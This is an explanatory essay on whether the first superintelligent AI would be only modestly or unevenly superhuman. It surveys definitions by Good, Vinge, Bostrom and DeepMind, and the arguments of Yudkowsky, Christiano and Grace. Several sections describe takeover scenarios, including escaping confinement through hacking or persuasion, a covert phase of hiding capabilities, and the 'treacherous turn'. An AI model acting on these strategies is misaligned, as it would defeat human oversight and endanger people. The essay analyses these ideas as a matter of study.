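# Whether the first superintelligent systems would be only modestly or unevenly superhuman

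## What superintelligence means, and the ways it could be partial

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is hypothetical AI that would far exceed human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. It would far surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person. Software already outperforms people in some fields, such as chess and protein structure prediction, but no existing system does so across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers who expect superintelligence disagree about what the first systems would be like. Some expect a system so far ahead of people in so many areas that humanity could not resist it. Others expect a system that is only slightly ahead, or very strong in some fields but weak in others, and think people could still overcome it.

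This disagreement is partly about machines and partly about what "superintelligence" means. Writers have used the word and its older equivalents for a human-like mind on fast hardware, for an enormous organisation of ordinary minds, and for a mind whose thoughts no person could follow. They have also differed widely on how capable a system must be to qualify. It is hard to tell whether two authors disagree without knowing which meaning and threshold each has in mind.

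### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's fast dog

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic account of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that now covers any feedback loop in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make.

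Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers all intellectual activities, but his argument uses only one, designing AI. A system that was superb at designing AI but hopeless at negotiation would not meet the definition, yet it could set off the intelligence explosion he described. The definition also compares the machine with individuals ("any man"), so a machine could meet it and still be less capable than a laboratory with ten thousand staff. Much of the later dispute about partial superintelligence depends on these two distinctions.

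Nearly thirty years later, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two grades of superhuman mind in *Technological Singularity*. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of their own time, and ten of those years would be about five minutes for the captors. Vinge called a mind that thinks like a human but much faster "weak superhumanity".

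"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-like mind running faster. Vinge admitted that he could not say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He clearly expected the answer to be no. The example illustrates that speed lets a mind do more of what it can already do, but need not give it abilities it lacks. It is weaker evidence about a fast human-like mind, because people write down what they learn and build on it, and have achieved a great deal in a thousand years. Weak superhumanity could still be dangerous, as in Vinge's example of a prisoner who escapes by thinking faster than his captors.

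### Bostrom's three forms

Most later authors start from the account in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. He concedes that this definition is vague, since quite different systems could meet it, so he distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

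A speed superintelligence, which Vinge called weak superhumanity, can do everything a human intellect can do, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a brain in detail. An emulation running at ten thousand times biological speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

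A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. Bostrom illustrates it with MegaEarth, a planet with our present means of communication and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Increasing the world's population by half would not meet this definition, nor would a better format for academic conferences. The threshold also depends on the date from which it is judged. Bostrom notes that the human population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so by that era's standards modern humanity might already be close to superintelligence.

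A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in kind, able to think thoughts that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing people with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals plans far ahead or reasons abstractly as people do. The difference comes from particular features of the human brain, including those that support complex language. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above chimpanzees or dolphins. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, notes that a system could be superintelligent in this sense without being better or faster at the things humans already do. On that reading, even quality superintelligence,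 the highest of the three forms, could be uneven.

Each form suits different work, and Bostrom calls the work that a form can do by itself its direct reach. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must be taken in order. Numbers help most when a task splits into pieces that can be solved and checked separately, or when it needs many perspectives. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone who thinks and acts ten times faster and so finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Quality matters most for problems whose parts depend on one another so closely that nobody can verify a partial solution. Bostrom doubts that an office full of hack writers could have produced *In Search of Lost Time*, and he suspects that some scientific and strategic problems are like that novel. But he ranks quality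 highest only "in some vague sense", because much depends on how fast, how numerous or how deep a given system is.

Indirect reach includes whatever a form could do after first building something else. Any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two and so do everything they can do, which is why Bostrom treats the three as equivalent in practice. The argument is sound, but it does not show on its own that a limited first system would escape human control. By the same reasoning, humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that people can eventually build a superintelligence. The difference is time, because Bostrom holds that any of the three forms could create the others sooner than people, starting from where they are now, could create any of them. A machine with a short direct reach and a long indirect one is therefore more dangerous the faster it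 can turn indirect reach into direct reach, and the more people let it do so.

### Height and evenness

People often confuse how far a machine surpasses humans with whether it does so in every field or only in some.

A system with a low but even advantage is modestly superhuman. It is better than the best people or teams at every task, but by a margin that human numbers, resources or tools might offset. An uneven advantage is called jaggedness, which means that the system's strengths and weaknesses are very different from the human pattern, with some abilities above human level and others below it. A system's capability floor is the level it reaches at the tasks it does worst. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) defines a jaggedness index that measures only how much a system's results, relative to people's, vary across tasks.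 A machine that beats humans by the same margin at every task therefore scores zero, and so does one that loses by the same margin at every task. Morris and colleagues observe that people are uneven too, so a machine with the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses would count as smooth.

Some invented scores make the distinction concrete. Suppose that the best human experts score 10 in each of five fields.

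| | Mathematics | Programming | Laboratory science | Persuasion | Long-range planning | Average | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human experts | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| System A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| System B | 20 | 18 | 14 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

Systems A and B have the same average, but A is modestly superhuman and B is jagged. Which is more capable depends on how a task combines the five skills. B is far better when a task needs only one brilliant result, such as finding a flaw in a cipher that nobody else can find. A is much better when a project needs all five skills, because weakness in any one of them can make the whole project fail.

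Economists have a standard way to express this kind of weakness, the harmonic mean, which is the number of skills divided by the sum of their reciprocals. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a model of how AI might change firms, uses it to score competence. A worker with 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an ordinary average of 5 but a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A worker with 5 for each skill has a competence of 5. The formula leaves System A at 12 and lowers System B to about 7, well below the human experts. The harmonic mean is an assumption, chosen because a shortage of any essential skill limits the whole output, and it would be a poor guide to the cipher.

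In the model, a jagged worker can also escape the penalty by working with someone who has the opposite strengths. If the coder joins a writer whose scores are the reverse, 1 and 9, the team averages 5 for each skill, and its competence is 5, compared with 1.8 for the coder alone. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". Human teams have it because people have different weaknesses. Copies of one AI model have the same weaknesses, so a thousand copies of System B would still score 3 for planning. To fill that gap, System B would need a different kind of AI or people willing to help.

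If each of System B's scores rose by 8 points, it would have 28 for mathematics and 11 for planning. It would be as uneven as before, but human experts could no longer beat it in any field. Unevenness gives people an advantage they can use only while the system's weakest abilities are below human level. A forecast that early superintelligence will be uneven therefore does not by itself imply that people will be able to cope with it.

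Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, including memory, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's ability to monitor and control its own thinking). For each faculty, they would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms. They describe three hypothetical systems, one with serious gaps, one above the human median in every faculty, and one that outperforms everyone in the sample in every faculty. They expect that a significant weakness in even one faculty would probably leave a system unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. A single summary figure hides such weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a system that beats humans in 80 percent of domains may be close to general intelligence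 or very far from it, depending on what the other 20 percent are.

### Where different authors set the bar

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), sets one of the highest bars for superintelligence. It reserves "ASI" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system must also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, and be superior in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. With 20,000 experts and a tenfold speed advantage, this means matching or exceeding 200,000 person-years of skilled work within one year. The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because human ability grows with human tools, and without a fixed date one could object that the experts might first build a superintelligence and have it solve the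 problem.

System B fails this test because it plans worse than people do, so it is not superhuman at virtually all tasks, however well it does at some. Genewein and colleagues exclude champions of a single domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo, for the same reason. System A might fail as well, since a small edge over individual experts does not imply an edge over an organisation of twenty thousand. It could perhaps pass by running many copies, because the definition lets a single ASI consist of millions of instances running in parallel. Still, this definition largely settles the question about the first superintelligence, because a system that was jagged or only slightly better than a person would not count as one.

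Systems that fall short of a definition of superintelligence could still arrive earlier and matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues accept this, and they expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. They allow that progress beyond it may be jagged too. How much earlier such systems would come depends partly on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. They estimate that it grows roughly tenfold a year, the product of cheaper hardware (1.5 times), greater investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times), rounded down.

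The DeepMind account is based in theory on the Legg–Hutter score, which measures intelligence by averaging an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. Because the score is an average, it can't be used to distinguish System A from System B. The account adds the requirement of evenness separately, with the words "virtually all".

Other definitions set a lower bar. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. The top level of an earlier DeepMind scheme, "Levels of AGI", is "superhuman", which means that a system outperforms every individual human but need not outperform organisations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the scheme grades performance, or depth, separately from generality,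 or breadth, which is close to the distinction between height and evenness. But the scheme has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, so it handles jagged systems badly, since they are neither narrow nor fully general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think breadth is a matter of degree and propose five levels of it.

*Organizing Intelligence*, by Imas and colleagues, uses another bar. ASI in its model exceeds every human at each productive task and at coordination, the skill of working well with others, and it coordinates so well that output per worker keeps rising however large the firm becomes. The paper calls AI "supercompetent" if it beats every human at the tasks themselves but does not coordinate that well. Such a system would be partial in a way the table above does not capture, because each copy would be excellent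 but many copies working together would be prone to the usual troubles of large organisations. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of both this paper and *From AGI to ASI*, which were published within months of each other. Authors choose a bar to suit the question they are asking, and it would be unwise to treat any one of them as settled doctrine.

Some writers don't require a superintelligence to be superhuman in every field. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom also speaks of "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and are of no use outside it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and rejects human performance as the natural yardstick. It proposes judging systems by how quickly and efficiently they acquire new skills that matter. By that standard, System B's score of 3 for planning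 would matter far less if B could raise it to 15 in a week than if B could not raise it at all.

The most unusual definition is in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It defines ASI as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. By this definition, people could never defeat a superintelligence that set out to destroy them, because an AI they could defeat would not count as one. That may be a reasonable way to define what the treaty is meant to prevent, but it is no evidence about whether people could defeat the first very capable systems. The treaty's definition is also neither strictly broader nor strictly narrower than DeepMind's. A system with a few lethal strengths and many harmless gaps might meet only the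 treaty's definition, and one that could outwork every research institute on Earth might meet only DeepMind's if the world were well defended.

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take complete control of the world. A project might gain one if its AI improved faster than rivals could copy it. Intelligence may help to produce such a lead, but whether a system has one depends on how it compares with everyone else. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023) observes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Similarly, an AI that would have overwhelmed the world of 2010 might not overwhelm a later one in which its opponents have AIs nearly as good.

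## The case that the first superintelligence would be far stronger than humanity

The best-known arguments that a superintelligence would overpower humanity come from Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The bluntest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the institute's president. The book argues that a superintelligence would crush humanity, and the publisher's summary adds that "the contest wouldn't even be close". The sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", according to the online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

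These authors don't all present the case in the same order, but it comes down to four steps.

1. The range of ability from an average person to a genius is small beside the range of possible minds, so AI progress need not pause just above it.
2. The skills that bring power, such as strategy, persuasion, hacking and technology research, draw on a shared general ability, so they rise together.
3. A stronger mind finds routes that its opponents have not imagined, so people cannot list its options in advance and block them.
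4. Such a system can hide its strength until it expects to win.

All four steps concern what a superintelligence could do. Bostrom argues separately that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of his central argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence would have the cognitive and physical means to take control of every resource on Earth, including people. The four steps are almost entirely about thinking, so the physical means are easy to overlook.

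### Room above the human range

Yudkowsky made the argument about the human range in a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*. People usually picture intelligence as a line with the "village idiot" at one end and Einstein at the other. Yudkowsky drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all close to the left end and a lot of empty space to their right. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts, and their brains differ far less in design from each other than from a chimpanzee's. Bostrom uses a version of the diagram in *Superintelligence*. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online book chapter, offers two reasons why evolution stopped where it did, neither of which applies to a computer: neurons fire slowly, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal.

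When Yudkowsky showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that it looked wrong and Einstein belonged far off to the right. Who is correct depends on what the line measures. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers loosely adapted from Bostrom's book, uses invented scores on two scales to show how much this matters.

| | Everyday scale | Evolutionary scale |
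|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 |
| Average person | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |

An AI that gained two points a year would need 70 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein on the everyday scale. On the evolutionary scale it would need only five, and five years later it would be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above the village idiot. The case for the evolutionary scale is that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. It needed no further time to produce Einstein, who was the result of random variation among people.

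Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, thinks this reasoning is a mistake. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), she asks readers to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look almost identical, although some barely move and others go at hundreds of miles per hour. Somebody building a car from scratch might conclude that it will soon match the fastest of them once it reaches two miles per hour. But the slow cars are rocket cars with faults such as a broken fuel tank. Repairing one might take an afternoon because the design work is already done, while a new car that can barely crawl may be two centuries of engineering away from a rocket car. Clever people may likewise be better-built copies of the same design. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, human ability would vary widely however hard it was to improve the design, so the range is weak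 evidence of how quickly AI engineers will cross it.

Yudkowsky has since conceded part of this, saying he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, though he puts that period at less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history. He did not withdraw his claim that there is a vast range of intelligence above Einstein's, and Grace's objection does not address that claim. In reply to a reader, Grace agreed that AI far beyond human abilities is likely.

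Another objection is that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that no single number can capture it without arbitrary choices. That is a good reason to distrust both columns of the table. But the first step doesn't need a single scale, as long as it is possible to surpass the best human at each important skill and nothing stops machines from doing so.

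The larger difficulty is that even if abilities far above the human range are possible, the first superintelligence might not have them. If each new AI system is only a little better than the one before, the first to overtake the best humans will be only a little better than they are. The first step of the argument therefore supports the view that a modest lead could later grow. The conclusion that the lead would be large from the outset also requires progress to come in jumps that are big compared with the human range.

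### Brainpower and culture

The main evidence that a lead in intelligence brings power is humanity's own position. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, but people keep them in zoos, which *Superintelligence FAQ* attributes to intelligence alone. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Bostrom makes the more careful claim that humans succeeded because slightly expanded mental faculties let them pass on culture better than other species, and that this suggests substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power.

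One participant in the reading group suggested that the decisive change for humans may have been a specific improvement in storing and communicating information, rather than general intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in the last 20,000 years, but human power has grown enormously, and accumulated knowledge is the obvious explanation. Comparative psychologists have found that young children differ from chimpanzees more in how readily they copy others than in how well they solve problems by themselves. If complex language was a threshold that can be crossed only once, an AI could not gain the same advantage from it. The AI might be a genius by human standards without surpassing people by as much as people surpass chimpanzees.

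In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times larger, with no special module for engineering. Small changes added up to an enormous difference in what the two species can do. They compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces, on average, slightly less than one new neutron and runs away if it produces slightly more. They leave open what carried humans past the threshold. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication valuable, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. They also concede that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, since AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the beginning.

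Defenders of the strong view can also accept the cultural explanation, that humans dominate other animals because they share knowledge well, and argue that machines that share it far better should have an even greater advantage. A human expert spends years training students who may never become as good, whereas a computer can copy everything an AI has learned in one operation. *Superintelligence FAQ* makes a related point about a lone human without tools, whom a pride of lions would kill. A lone superintelligence would be better placed because it would arrive in a civilisation full of machines to use and people to persuade.

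The cultural explanation is probably right about much of human history, and it weakens the comparison with animals but doesn't remove the danger. Unlike chimpanzees, which could not read human books or use human tools, people would share much of what an early superintelligence knew and would have other AI systems to help them use it. An advantage that depends on accumulating and exchanging knowledge also takes time to build, and people might slow its growth by restricting how AI systems communicate. They would have less chance against a single mind that could work out everything it needed alone.

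### The skills that confer power

Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter in a struggle for control. A system has a superpower if it greatly outperforms humans at the corresponding task.

| Superpower | What it would be useful for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving the system's own intelligence |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
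| Social manipulation | Winning support, steering people's decisions and talking its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Stealing computing power, money and infrastructure, and breaking out of confinement |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance and other powerful technology |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence, services and hardware |

One reason to expect a single system to have all six is that they may depend on the same underlying ability. *General intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that bees are born able to build hives and beavers to build dams, while a human can look at both and imagine a huge dam reinforced with honeycomb. People can learn skills that evolution never prepared them for, which suggests a central capacity that works across many fields. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*,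 a forum essay, presents the most extreme version of this idea. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between, so a genius engineer would also be a genius schemer. The essay does not claim to speak for Yudkowsky or Soares.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) disputes Bostrom's argument on this point. It argues that he uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. A machine that can do everything people can do would plausibly acquire all six superpowers. But such a broad collection of abilities may have no common quantity that the machine could keep increasing, which rapid self-improvement seems to require. A machine that is only excellent at planning might never become good at persuasion. The critique concludes that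 no single sense makes every part of Bostrom's argument plausible.

This is a fair criticism of the claim that the skills must rise together. It is a weaker objection to the idea of self-improvement because, as one reader replied, an AI could work on several abilities at once.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, doubts in *The mistake of conflating intelligence* (2026) that power has much to do with brilliance. He notes that physicists do not run the world, and argues that the most powerful people are powerful because many others trust them or accept their authority. A president, for example, commands a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel accepts that an AI could seek power, but argues that training a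 system to be very good at jobs such as coding does little to give it power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways before any single AI outthinks the world.

The usual answer is that winning trust is a skill. *Superintelligence FAQ* warns against picturing an AI as a nerd who is brilliant with technology but hopeless with people, and gives Hitler as an example of how much damage one human persuader can do. It also cites Satoshi Nakamoto, who published the design for Bitcoin on a cryptography forum and became a multibillionaire without anyone knowing who he was. Both examples show that an individual can gain great power from a small beginning, but they are chosen from among people who succeeded. Many gifted speakers and programmers never gained such power, and luck and circumstances made much of the difference.

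Bostrom accepts that AI systems might have very different skill profiles, but says a system with one of the six superpowers could use it to gain the rest, so his case does not require all six to arrive together. *Superintelligence 8* gives the example of an AI that is strong at AI research and builds its own social skills. Members of the reading group suggested that a superb manipulator could get human researchers to improve it, and that a superb hacker or entrepreneur could get the money to pay for the work.

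This version of the second step is more robust because it would work for an uneven system with a large advantage in only one field. But it takes time, and the system has to avoid being stopped before it finishes. System B, the invented example with a score of 18 for programming and 3 for long-range planning, might be able to write itself a better planner. Until then, it would have to rely on its existing planning ability to keep the project secret.

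### Strategies that nobody foresees

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a game against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player can confidently predict that Carlsen will win but can't predict his moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does. If Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, the player should wonder what they have missed.

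A player is "instrumentally efficient" relative to an opponent if the opponent cannot identify any way in which the player is failing to pursue its goals. An efficient player can still make mistakes. Magnus Carlsen loses to the best chess programs, but an amateur without a computer should not expect to find the moves Carlsen should have made. Share prices have a similar property. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because he enjoyed *Super Mario Bros.* is relying on information the sellers already have. The market will often be wrong about next week's price, but very few people can tell in which direction. If a superintelligence were efficient relative to humanity, a human list of its possible plans would be of little use, because the superintelligence would know every plan on the list and probably a better one.

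Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that the third step requires a large gap in ability. A chess player who is only moderately better than you will usually beat you, but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognise. The full version of the step therefore fails for a modestly superhuman system, and more clearly for a jagged one, whose errors in its weak fields might be obvious. A weaker version still holds. If people can see the flaw in a plan, a system at least as clever as they are can probably see it too, so a defence should not rely on the system overlooking something obvious.

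Moves that nobody foresees may also fail to win. In the chess example, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a stronger player can win with fewer pieces, and that the greater the difference in skill, the more pieces he must give up to make the game roughly even. Some handicap would therefore cancel out any given advantage in skill. Humanity would begin the contest with the factories, the armies, the power stations and the computers on which the AI runs. The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* similarly complains that stories of AI takeover treat intelligence as power in itself, when it is only potential power that somebody has to turn into results, often painstakingly, in an unforgiving world.

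*Superintelligence FAQ* replies that lions discussing what humans might do would have dismissed nuclear weapons as silly. That is a good reason for humility about what is possible, but it doesn't help estimate how likely a decisive invention is or how long it would take to build. Bostrom retells a more concrete scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI works out how to design proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades somebody to mix the products into the first parts of a tiny manufacturing system. Each step raises a separate technical question. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes investigating such questions by choosing a specific technology, specifying the AI's abilities and resources, and estimating how long the AI would take to develop the technology or what it would need. Such work could show that some feared routes are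 slow and others alarmingly quick, though it would miss any routes that nobody had thought of.

### Hiding strength until it can win

Bostrom's route to a decisive strategic advantage begins with a system that is good enough at AI research to improve itself. It gains the other superpowers, perhaps quickly, and then enters what he calls a covert preparation phase, in which it makes long-term plans, behaves as its developers want and conceals how capable it has become. If they have confined it, it may use persuasion or hacking to get out. It acts openly only when it is strong enough that human opposition no longer matters.

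He calls the change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". A weak system with harmful goals has good reason to cooperate, because its developers would otherwise shut it down or alter it. A weak system with harmless goals would cooperate too. Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of how a system will behave once nobody can stop it, and developers may grow more confident just as that point approaches.

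This step needs the smallest lead of the four. People no smarter than their employers have deceived them for years. A system has to understand that others are watching, know roughly what they would object to, and avoid giving itself away. A jagged system might manage that while being worse than humans at much else, although a serious weakness in planning or self-control could expose it.

Knowing when to stop hiding is harder. A system with an overwhelming lead could succeed even if it slightly misjudged its chances, but one that was only slightly ahead would have to predict the outcome of a close contest against opponents it might not fully understand. And if its developers were about to replace it with a newer model, or a rival's AI was about to overtake it, even a poor chance of success now could be better for its goals than none later. Early systems might therefore stop hiding and fail,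 which would give people a warning that Bostrom's scenario leaves out. The failed attempts might also do serious damage.

Yudkowsky and Soares think their conclusion holds whether or not the first superintelligence has a huge lead on the day it appears. On the supplement's page about thresholds, they write that a sudden takeoff is decently likely, but that their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. They reject waiting to react until an AI is a little better than every human at every mental task, because very little time might then be left. Their view is thus compatible with a first superintelligence that is only modestly superhuman, provided that people fail to stop what comes next while it is still beatable.

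## The case that it would be only a little stronger and people would keep the upper hand

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the first superintelligence might be only slightly more capable than people, but they fear what would come next. Other writers think people would keep the upper hand if its lead were small, because the world would already have AI nearly as good, and the system's opponents would own most of the computers, money and weapons.

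These writers make different forecasts. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects AI to become vastly superhuman and very dangerous, but not through one system that leaps far ahead of the rest. Katja Grace, who made the comparison with rocket cars, questions whether outthinking every individual person would bring much power. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the usual notion of superintelligence is incoherent, and expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI. Most of the arguments for a small lead come from Christiano, while most of the arguments that people could cope with one come from the others.

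### The slightly weaker system that comes first

Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led OpenAI's work on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. His best-known statement of the argument is the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the essay revived some of the economist Robin Hanson's older arguments for gradual progress and added new ones.

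The essay's premise is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one. That system would be almost as useful, so companies and armies would already be using it, with almost as much effect on economic growth and military power. The incredibly intelligent system would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

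The doubtful step is inferring that systems almost as capable would have almost as much effect. Christiano defends it by arguing that developers compete to make AI useful, and that a quality many people are working to improve usually improves steadily. Humans did pull away from chimpanzees abruptly, but evolution was not selecting either species for its ability to build technology, so he thinks that jump is a poor guide to what engineers will produce when they aim for usefulness.

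Yudkowsky replied that a precursor can contain nearly all of a later system's technology and have almost none of its effect. A nuclear reactor just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction is one example. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its plans from its operators would have good reason to do nothing, while one that could hide everything might act. These examples show that smooth technical progress can have sudden consequences, but not that AI has a threshold of this kind just above the human level.

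AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies. AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to them, but it considers the question open.

Games offer mixed evidence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the worst Go professionals to never losing one against the best. Chess took much longer. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997, according to *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022). But Christiano's argument depends more on how far the best program is ahead of the second best than on how fast AI passes human players, and neither history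 settles the size of that lead.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, applied the argument to Yudkowsky's scenarios, which often involve an AI that easily builds nanotechnology and overwhelms humanity after a single failure. Christiano agreed that this could happen if someone were magically handed such a system. But he argued that in practice, earlier systems would already have either killed people in more mundane ways or greatly advanced human research. The first AI able to defeat humanity would therefore be less impressive than the one Yudkowsky describes, or would face opponents with much better tools.

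Christiano also doubted that AI systems would conceal their strength while they waited for an opportunity, as in Bostrom's covert preparation phase. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training tends to eliminate systems that hold back. He expected that before an AI could design nanotechnology, people would have seen one do something slightly less remarkable. This is a good argument against hidden abilities, but it doesn't cover hidden motives, since Christiano accepts that, beyond some level of ability, systems with a wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence.

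Christiano expects self-improvement to be gradual too, because AI systems would do it through research, much as people do. He thinks that by the time they could double the pace of AI research, they could also greatly speed up research on alignment. Yudkowsky expects systems that powerful to be expert manipulators, which would make their help hard to trust. Christiano thinks superhuman research ability is more likely to come before superhuman persuasion, since developers would train the systems for research. He also claimed that AI would make human work on alignment obsolete while AI was still worse than people in many important ways. When a reader questioned this, he withdrew the claim and said that people would probably still have something to add.

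Christiano still did not expect people to keep control. In the same list, he writes that AI will ultimately be "wildly superhuman", that the world could go from feeling AI's large effects to being unrecognisable within years or even months, and that there is a good chance of an abrupt coup that people could hardly resist. In his account, continuous progress gives people warnings and better tools, but they could still fail to make good use of them.

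### Why a clever machine might not be a powerful one

Grace disputes the inference from greater intelligence to greater power. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so she is arguing about modestly superhuman systems. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people discovered, built and organised.

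Grace extends the cultural argument about why humans dominate other animals to a single AI. If one person contributes only a tiny amount to technology, a mind twice as clever as anyone alive contributes only twice as much. It can buy a larger share of what society makes, but it doesn't get technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. Grace estimates that expecting a somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons alone is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

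She gives an exception in a footnote. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. The first AI to solve a problem of difficulty 10 is only slightly better than the best individual, but it has also overtaken humanity as a whole. The same may be true wherever progress depends on a few brilliant people.

Grace also thinks a moderately superhuman AI would more naturally sell its work, as households do, than build up a private stock of inventions. If its owners keep the proceeds, the AI gains little. It might have no right to own property, hold office or sign contracts. Employers might prefer a less capable combination of people and simple software because they can't verify the AI's goals.

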